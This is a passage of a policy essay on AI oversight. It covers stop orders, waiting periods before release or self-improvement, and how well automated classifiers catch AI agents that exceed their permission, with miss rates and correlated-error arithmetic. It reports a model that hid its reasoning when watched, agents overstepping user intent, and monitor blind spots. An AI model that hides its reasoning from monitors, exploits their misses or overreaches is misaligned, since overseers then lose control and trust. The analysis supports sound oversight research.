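| Who may stop it? | The person overseeing it; the organization using it must suspend it if it sees a risk | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The FAA |
| On what evidence? | Reason to think there is a risk | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | Early evidence from two crashes |
| In what state is it left? | A "safe state", which the Act doesn't define | Weights and operating data preserved | On the ground; planes already in the air could land as planned |
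| When may it restart? | Not specified | Not specified | When each plane has had the required repairs |

Restart conditions also affect how readily officials should order a stop. If p is the chance that the danger is real, H the harm that a stop would prevent, c the hourly cost of the stop and T its length in hours, then stopping is worthwhile when

p × H > c × T

Suppose an AI system could cause $100 million in harm, the level of damage in the Kill Switch Act, and stopping it costs users $200,000 an hour. If engineers can check and restart the system within three hours, stopping it is worthwhile when the chance of that harm is above 0.6%. If the stop lasts 19 days, as it did for Fable 5, the chance must be above 91%. These costs are invented, but they show why an official without a quick way to clear a system might wait until the danger is nearly certain, which may be too late.

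Perez recommends that every stop order give reasons, state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they have been met, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. Orders under the Kill Switch Act have no expiry date, so a mistaken one could last until an official or a court lifted it. With automatic expiry, however, a dangerous system could restart if an agency missed a deadline. Expiry makes sense for orders based on early suspicion, but not once someone has confirmed a fault.

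## Should a new frontier model wait before it is released or used to build the next one?

Unlike an order to stop a running AI system, a waiting period requires no evidence of danger, because it applies to every new model above a certain level. Lawmakers could require one before a developer releases a model to the public, or before the developer uses the model to help build its successor. Developers usually start building the successor before the public release, and nobody outside the company sees them do it.

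A wait before release gives testers time to learn how customers might misuse a model. During the wait, though, thieves could still copy the model from the developer's computers, or the model could act against its instructions there. In a January 2025 essay listed in its *Updates*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argued that pre-release testing is not enough because models can be dangerous before they are released.

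Delaying a model's release can also lengthen the time in which only its developer has it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives one date for internal access to Mythos Preview and another for its release. If a law delayed only release, a company could use its best model for research throughout the wait.

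### Before release

The main federal policy on release is voluntary. In Executive Order 14,409, signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. An express clause provides that nothing in the framework authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that the clause covers the development of models as well as their release.

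That clause limits what agencies can build on the order. It wouldn't prevent Congress from requiring a wait.

Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that the 30-day period replaced a planned 90 days. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that Trump had been due to sign a similar draft on May 21 but withdrew it over concerns about American competitiveness. Mondaq also suggests that participation could become close to mandatory in practice, since a company that refused would risk national security scrutiny. The Commerce Department issued a directive against Anthropic ten days after the order, which gives companies a reason to take that risk seriously.

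No US state appears to require a fixed wait. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. As Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* explained shortly before he signed it, large developers must publish their safety policies and a description of each model, but legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they can keep using the model in the meantime. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, test the models and reduce serious risks. It sets no minimum time between finishing a model and selling it, and mostly exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

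The waits that do happen are largely the developer's choice, and the developer also decides what to do if the tests are inconclusive. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. More time might have helped the testers design better tests, but a rule that required only a set number of days would have let OpenAI release the model after that wait even if the results were still inconclusive.

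### A speed limit on self-improvement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the leading proposal for the second kind of wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026. It outlines five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on self-improvement, and government control over the pace of the frontier.

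The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build more capable AI, then using that AI to do the same. Amodei sees this as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding, and that successor would do the same. Amodei thinks AI can't yet do this but might be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

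Amodei proposes a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could be used to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release, a training run or an internal deployment that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process.

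Anthropic is trying a shorter, self-imposed wait. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Tech Trenches notes that alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and that Amodei calls the rule an experiment. The Straits Times, under the same headline as Reuters, reports that Anthropic may lengthen the period. Amodei argues that even a short delay keeps a new model from being used immediately to build the next one.

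The trial's 14-day rule doesn't depend on what rivals do, which is a small change of position for Anthropic. In June, the company said it would slow down only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*. Anthropic argued that a halt by one company would merely change who was ahead.

No bill yet existed to make the speed limit law. Tech Trenches points out that the essay names no sponsor or committee for it, and that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October, was much narrower. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

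### How fast Anthropic is moving

The case for a speed limit depends on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5 and quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

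The main published evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's own index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate that the use of AI accounted for 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, without AI it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

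METR gave much less weight to informal staff polls, in which users of the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and making one person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. People still directed most of the work, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

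The estimate could be too high or too low. Infobae notes that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline period. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, and METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent this in the next 12 months. METR was not confident in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

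Readers can't check much of this. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a real risk with a published report in any country, but not with a confidential briefing for the legislators whom Amodei is asking to pass a law.

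Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own research, which is also a reason for caution. METR's evidence is stronger than DeepMind's small survey, but the two companies may simply differ, and neither result describes the whole industry.

### The arithmetic of a wait

Suppose each model takes g days to build with its predecessor's help, and nobody can start on the next one until a wait of w days has passed. Each generation then takes g + w days instead of g, so the rate of progress falls by

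w ÷ (g + w)

If a generation takes 120 days, Anthropic's 14-day wait lengthens it to 134 days and slows the cycle by about 10%. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, lengthens it to 195 days and slows the cycle by about 38%. If the current pace is twice the old one, as METR estimates, Anthropic would still move at about 1.2 times the old pace with a 75-day wait. A 120-day wait would double the length of the cycle and return Anthropic to the old pace.

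These are upper limits, because research wouldn't stop during the wait. Staff could keep using the previous model, run experiments, prepare data and build computing capacity. If work continues at a fraction q of full speed, the wait costs only (1 − q)w days, and the slowdown is

(1 − q)w ÷ (g + (1 − q)w)

For example, if a new model lets researchers work 25% faster than the old one, they work at 80% of full speed while they wait for it. A 75-day wait then delays each generation by 15 days.

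| Wait | Generation if all work stops | Slowdown | Slowdown if work continues at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 134 days | 10% | 2% |
| 60 days | 180 days | 33% | 9% |
| 75 days | 195 days | 38% | 11% |
| 90 days | 210 days | 43% | 13% |

The effect therefore depends heavily on how much better each new model is at research. If the improvement is small, the wait has little effect, but using the model at once is also less risky. If a new model doubled the speed of research, q would be 0.5 and a 75-day wait would slow the cycle by about 24%. An advantage of the rule is that it slows a company most when its models are improving fastest.

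The 120-day generation is an assumption, and recent generations may have been shorter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training in July, in August–September and in September–October. They were perhaps 45 days apart. If each had depended entirely on the one before, a 75-day wait would have slowed that cycle by more than 60%. But Anthropic was probably developing them partly in parallel. If it kept finishing a model every 45 days, one more would be finished before the first came out of its wait, so researchers would always be working with a model that was a generation or two old.

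Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has estimated the effect with a more detailed model. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Adopting Anthropic's 14-day rule throughout that period would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The ranges around these medians are wide. The estimates also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which Lifland calls generous.

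The estimates are well below the upper limits in the table. At 195 days per generation, a year's progress would arrive about seven and a half months late, compared with Lifland's estimate of two months for the first milestone.

### What people would do in the meantime

Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), discusses how extra time could be used. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A 14-day wait gives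 researchers much less time than that, and so does a 90-day wait unless it applies to many generations of models.

The nearer-term work is testing. Under the November principles, a company would have to assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security risks each time it began training the model or deploying it internally. A government agency or licensed outsider would test the model. The embedded evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model.

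METR's work gives a rough idea of how long such checks take. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar test of OpenAI's monitoring, with someone from the research group Redwood Research, also took three weeks. Both tests would be too long for a 14-day wait, but a 75-day wait would leave time to fix what they found and test again. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, about as long as a 75-day wait.

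Anthropic has also described a separate delay, in which it put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that this let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

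The exemption for safety work makes the time more useful. AI already does some of this research well. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers, over similar periods of five to seven days. Two such projects would fit into the 14-day wait. But the exemption also lets a company check its security with its newest and least understood model from the first day. The wait limits how quickly one model can be used to build the next, but a company would need separate restrictions to keep an untested model away from sensitive systems.

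The speed limit also doesn't require anyone to approve the model. When the wait ends, the company can start using the model for research unless the agency has extended the wait or the government has blocked the model. Like the FDA's 30-day rule for drug trials, this arrangement works only if the agency has enough expert staff to object in time. Lifland supports a power to block models but expects contested judgment calls, because the science of assessing their risks is still immature.

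### Too weak, or aimed at the wrong thing

Lifland supports waiting periods and wants longer ones, but doubts that they are nearly enough. Lifland thinks very low risk would require many years of slowdown, and that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Lifland also favors capping the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. A cap would still limit research if researchers switched to an older model, which is the main way to avoid a waiting period.

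The AI Futures Project's most quoted estimate is that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continued during the delay, and the later training run can use what the staff learned. People who cite this estimate against the 14-day rule are confusing two policies. Lifland calls the effect of the 14-day rule "non-negligible" and also sees value in practicing the technique.

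Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. If companies need another year or two to learn how to make very capable models safe, a series of 75-day waits could provide a useful part of that time, but not if they need ten years.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who recently joined OpenAI, objects from the other side. Writing for himself in Hyperdimensional the week after METR's report, before Amodei's November essay, Ball distinguished two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when railroads carried the materials for more railroads. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor autonomously, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Ball thinks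 METR found good evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people usually specified those tasks.

Ball also questions METR's reasoning about computing power. Training compute may not explain the acceleration, but companies have also enormously increased the compute they use to run models, which write code, design experiments and generate data. Part of what looks like AI improving AI may therefore be the result of companies paying to run more of it. If so, a wait would slow development less than it appears to, because a company could run more copies of an older model.

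Ball would support laws that keep people in control of AI development, and backs embedded evaluators, incident reports and audits. But he opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI, because the same research could produce new medicines, find software flaws and make AI safer.

The objection has some force against the proposal, even though a temporary wait isn't a ban and Amodei also wants to draw a line somewhere short of full autonomy. The wait would apply however closely people directed the work, so a company whose researchers read every result would lose the same 75 days as one that left everything to its agents. Lawmakers could shorten the wait for companies that proved people were in charge, but inspectors would then have to determine whether people were directing the work or were only nominally in charge.

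The best reply to Ball is that weak recursion may turn into strong recursion gradually, with no obvious moment to act. Tech Trenches cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The estimate depends on what counts as leading, but if it is even roughly right, a law that waited for clear proof of strong recursion could easily come too late.

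### Checking from outside

Tech Trenches questions whether anyone outside Anthropic could know that a delay took place. Nobody outside saw the original November date for the training run, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough for the run to start. The blog accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's October filing for its stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. The 14-day rule has no comparable backing. According to the post, the essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the new model.

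Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, which the September essay describes as the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable. They could probably check whether a company had waited more easily than they could check most safety promises, because staff reach a large model through the company's own servers, which can log every request. An evaluator could compare those logs with the date training ended. But this requires full access, and thezvi argues that companies have not given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. At Anthropic, METR had a better experience with access than with publication.

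Some parts of the rule would be hard to check even with complete logs. A company could keep making small adjustments to a model and decide for itself when training had ended and the waiting period had begun. It could also improve its models in many small steps, so that no model was "significantly" more capable than the last. The line between safety work and capability work is often unclear because, as Ball notes, research on alignment and on how models work internally can also improve capabilities. For example, a team could use the new model to find out why training runs become unstable and call this safety research, even though the work would also make the next model train faster.

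A regulator could deal with the first two problems by starting the waiting period when a model first passes a fixed test, and by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. Both require an agreed measure of capability. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier.

### Rivals and China

A company that waits alone, like one that reviews carefully, can lose business to domestic rivals. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A law requiring every company to wait would remove most of this problem within the US. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, so the largest companies might accept a common rule.

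The leading companies would also find a wait easiest to bear. Tech Trenches argues that testing, evaluators and a 60-to-90-day wait are affordable for a company that has just raised $81 billion, but costly for one still trying to reach the frontier. Because the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, it would not apply to small developers until they caught up, when a delay would cost them the most.

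Competition with China is the more serious objection. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines how much of its lead the US would lose by slowing down. Publicly released Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and the article adds about two months for models that American companies hold back. Much of China's progress depends on following closely behind. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which alone should give them a lead of around 13 months. Chinese developers recover perhaps half of that by training on the outputs of American models, and they narrow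 the gap further by copying proven methods and buying older training data cheaply.

Waiting before release and waiting before internal use therefore affect the US lead differently. If American companies delay releases by six months, Chinese developers have nothing newer to copy for six months, so the gap may stay the same or widen. A wait before internal use slows the American frontier itself. If it stopped all work for 75 of every 195 days, US companies would lose about four and a half months of progress in a year, which is half or more of their lead. If work continued at 80% speed, they would lose about six weeks. ChinaTalk expects limits on development to erase a good part of the lead but not all of it, because a slower frontier also gives Chinese developers less to follow.

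These estimates rely on thin evidence about how much China copies. American companies are trying to prevent copying, and if they succeed, Chinese progress will depend less on American progress. An American slowdown would then delay China less, but China would also start further behind. On the current numbers, the objection is weak against a 14-day wait, moderate against a 75-day wait, and strong against the multiyear slowdown Lifland wants, which is why Lifland's plan depends on an agreement with China.

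### A limit on capability instead of time

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting AI capability directly. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes two principles. The first is to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, because humans might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. This limit could rise over time. The second is to require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

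The idea has a precedent in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that the leading projects could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. The 2026 version replaces the annual rate with a condition. A waiting period lets a company with poor safeguards proceed once the time has passed, whereas a threshold holds it back until its safeguards are good enough and lets a company that is ready early proceed without waiting. Amodei's separate proposal to let the government block models works similarly. A law could also combine a threshold with a minimum wait.

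OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words (or parts of words) that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. If it raised that probability to one in two, its perplexity would fall to 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is precise and takes little compute, and a regulator could calculate it on secret text so that developers couldn't prepare for it. But two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in their abilities as agents, because companies also train them by trial and error on tasks such as coding. This is presumably why OpenAI wants to use other tests too.

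OpenAI also wants the first threshold to depend mainly on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. It said its pause in September hurt its competitive position. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards are needed so that careful developers don't fall behind. Tech Trenches objects that the proposal contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Without those, each company would decide for itself whether its safeguards were adequate, as OpenAI did when it released Astra after its testers couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

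## How well does software oversee other software?

A waiting period can delay a model's release by weeks, but once the model is in use it may act thousands of times an hour. Companies increasingly have those actions checked by an automated overseer, software that monitors, approves or blocks what another automated system does. An overseer can keep up with the agent and doesn't get approval fatigue, but even a small error rate produces many mistakes when it checks millions of actions.

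### How Anthropic's classifier works

Anthropic added "auto mode" to Claude Code on March 24, 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). It hands most permission decisions to a classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions into allowed and blocked. Auto mode began as an option, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the default on every plan.

Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent finds the branches on the team's shared server and proposes a command that would delete many of them at once. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens to a proposed action:

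1. Fixed rules allow actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file, or editing one inside the project, where developers can review the change later.
2. The classifier gives a quick yes or no on everything else, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the same model looks at the action again and reasons step by step before it decides.
4. If the second answer is also to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and passes the case to a person, which is called escalation. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the session.

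The classifier should block the deletion in this example because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Anthropic took the example from its log of real incidents.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, where an attacker might have planted instructions, and uses a separate program to scan incoming web pages and files for such instructions. The classifier did worse at spotting unauthorized actions when Anthropic tested it with the full record. Without that record, however, it sometimes can't determine whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up.

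OpenAI released a similar reviewer for its Codex agent in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex took 9,280 of them within a sandbox, a restricted area where it needs no permission. The reviewer examined the other 720 and approved 713. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Without the reviewer, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

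### What it misses

In March, Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding the second check cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Some rise was inevitable because the second check looks only at what the first has flagged, so it can cancel correct alarms as well as false ones but can't catch a harmful action that the first missed.

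The test had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

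*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode independently and found a much worse result, using tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the permission were deliberately ambiguous. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 that didn't (19.8%). The 81.0% includes actions that the fixed rules had allowed. Among actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3%.

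BestHub points out that this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because the two tests used different data. Ambiguous requests are the hardest kind, and ordinary work probably contains fewer of them. But people give agents vague instructions too, so a regulator who knew only the 17% figure would overestimate how well software oversees other software.

| Test | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
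|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: employees' real sessions | 17% (52 overeager actions) | 0.4% (10,000 ordinary actions) |
| Anthropic, March: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, August: 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | Not measured |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate*: ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |
| OpenAI, April: artificial overeager actions | 9.7% | Not measured |

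An overseer's miss rate therefore means little without a description of the test. Developers can also lower the rate for a particular kind of attack. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack the classifier, strengthened it, and let Apollo try again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

### Compared with a person clicking "approve"

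The best argument for automated overseers is that the human review they replace is often poor or absent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents already write more code than people can thoroughly check. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether. For those users, a classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions is much better than no checks.

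The classifier also did far better than people who were checking the commands. It blocked 89% of the planted commands, while Anthropic's paid testers had rejected only 13.6% of them, and its rate didn't fall during long sessions as theirs had. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers rejected only six that it had allowed. Having a tester review everything the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

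The comparison is less reliable for real work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may be doing riskier work. The comparison also relies on another AI model's grading of the harm. A careful expert could still do better than the classifier, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

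### Five thousand alarms a day

Even a good overseer produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its overseer catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It raises 90 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones, or 5,090 in total, so only one alarm in 57 is real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

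b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

where b is the share of actions that are harmful, m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate.

If people had to examine every alarm for two minutes, they would need about 170 hours a day. That would take 27 people, each spending 80% of an eight-hour shift on reviews. Each would handle about 190 alarms per shift, of which three or four would be real. Someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 98% of the time, which makes it hard to stay alert. If the reviewers missed 30% of the real alarms, as people did with rare targets in Wolfe's experiment, they would let 27 of the 90 through. The overseer never flagged another ten, so 37 of the 100 harmful actions would go ahead.

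A higher catch rate would hardly change the reviewers' work. If the overseer caught 99 of the 100 harmful actions, reviewers would face 5,099 alarms, of which one in 52 would be real. Halving the false alarm rate to 0.25% instead would cut the total to about 2,590, with one in 29 real. Anthropic's second check is worth having for this reason. At the rates Anthropic measured, the first check alone would raise about 85,000 false alarms among these million actions. Adding the second would cut that to about 4,000 but let through about ten more harmful actions.

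The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how many actions are harmful, and nobody knows that number exactly. If ten actions a day were harmful instead of 100, only one alarm in 557 would be real. This problem is less visible in laboratory tests because so many of the actions in them are harmful. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, more than half of the actions exceeded the user's permission, so more than half of the alarms were real even though the classifier's false alarm rate was nearly 20%.

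Anthropic and OpenAI avoid most human review by sending blocked actions back to the agent. After a false alarm, the agent usually only has to try again. If OpenAI's sample is typical, about 300 of a million actions would reach a person, which is ten hours of reading at two minutes each. But Anthropic's classifier escalates to a person when the agent has been blocked repeatedly, which suggests that the agent is stuck, not necessarily that the action is dangerous. An agent might propose something disastrous once, accept the block and move on, and nobody would know unless they read the logs.

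### When two overseers miss the same thing

Adding a second overseer is an obvious way to reduce misses. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same action only 1% of the time. But if the same actions tend to deceive both, the improvement is much smaller. The chance that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the result for unrelated mistakes, and the second is the extra overlap. With two miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

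One overseer misses ten of the 100 harmful actions a day. Adding a second would reduce that to one if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, but only to five or six if the correlation were 0.5. It would also add false alarms, because either overseer can block an action. If false alarms are also correlated at 0.5, the total would rise from about 5,000 to 7,500 a day, which is about 550 more false alarms for each additional harmful action caught.

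Two studies from 2025 found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

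When one model grades another, errors they share distort the results, because the grader will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would explain. They had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more like themselves, even after allowing for actual differences in accuracy. For example, Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5 model judged a much smaller Qwen2.5 model to be 71% correct and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51% on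 the multiple-choice version of the questions.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, AI overseers are becoming less independent of the models they check while people rely on them more. However, these models are now old, and both studies mainly used test questions, so the same correlations may not apply to dangerous commands.

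Later studies have measured how much a whole panel of judges is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The number of independent votes that a panel provides is roughly

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges this gives 2.18. At the same correlation, no number of additional judges could raise it above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

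Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, which could inflate the overlap in the judges' errors. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a different task, where it was right 93% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat better result, 3.51 independent votes from ten judges. Choosing judges from different model families or changing the style of their instructions did not eliminate the shared errors.

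*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap in errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

People and software can miss the same dangerous commands, probably because some look harmless to both. Anthropic's classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands. The testers rejected six of those 116, but would have rejected about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's.

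### A different kind of check

If another language model adds little, a different kind of check may add more. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) explores this approach and cites a system that calls on a logic-solving program when five models split three to two, because one more vote can then change the outcome.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, shows how much a simple program can contribute. Xu's models had to judge whether an assistant had given one customer another customer's data. Sometimes nobody could tell from a single conversation, because a stranger's address looks like any other address. Xu expresses the limit as

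accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

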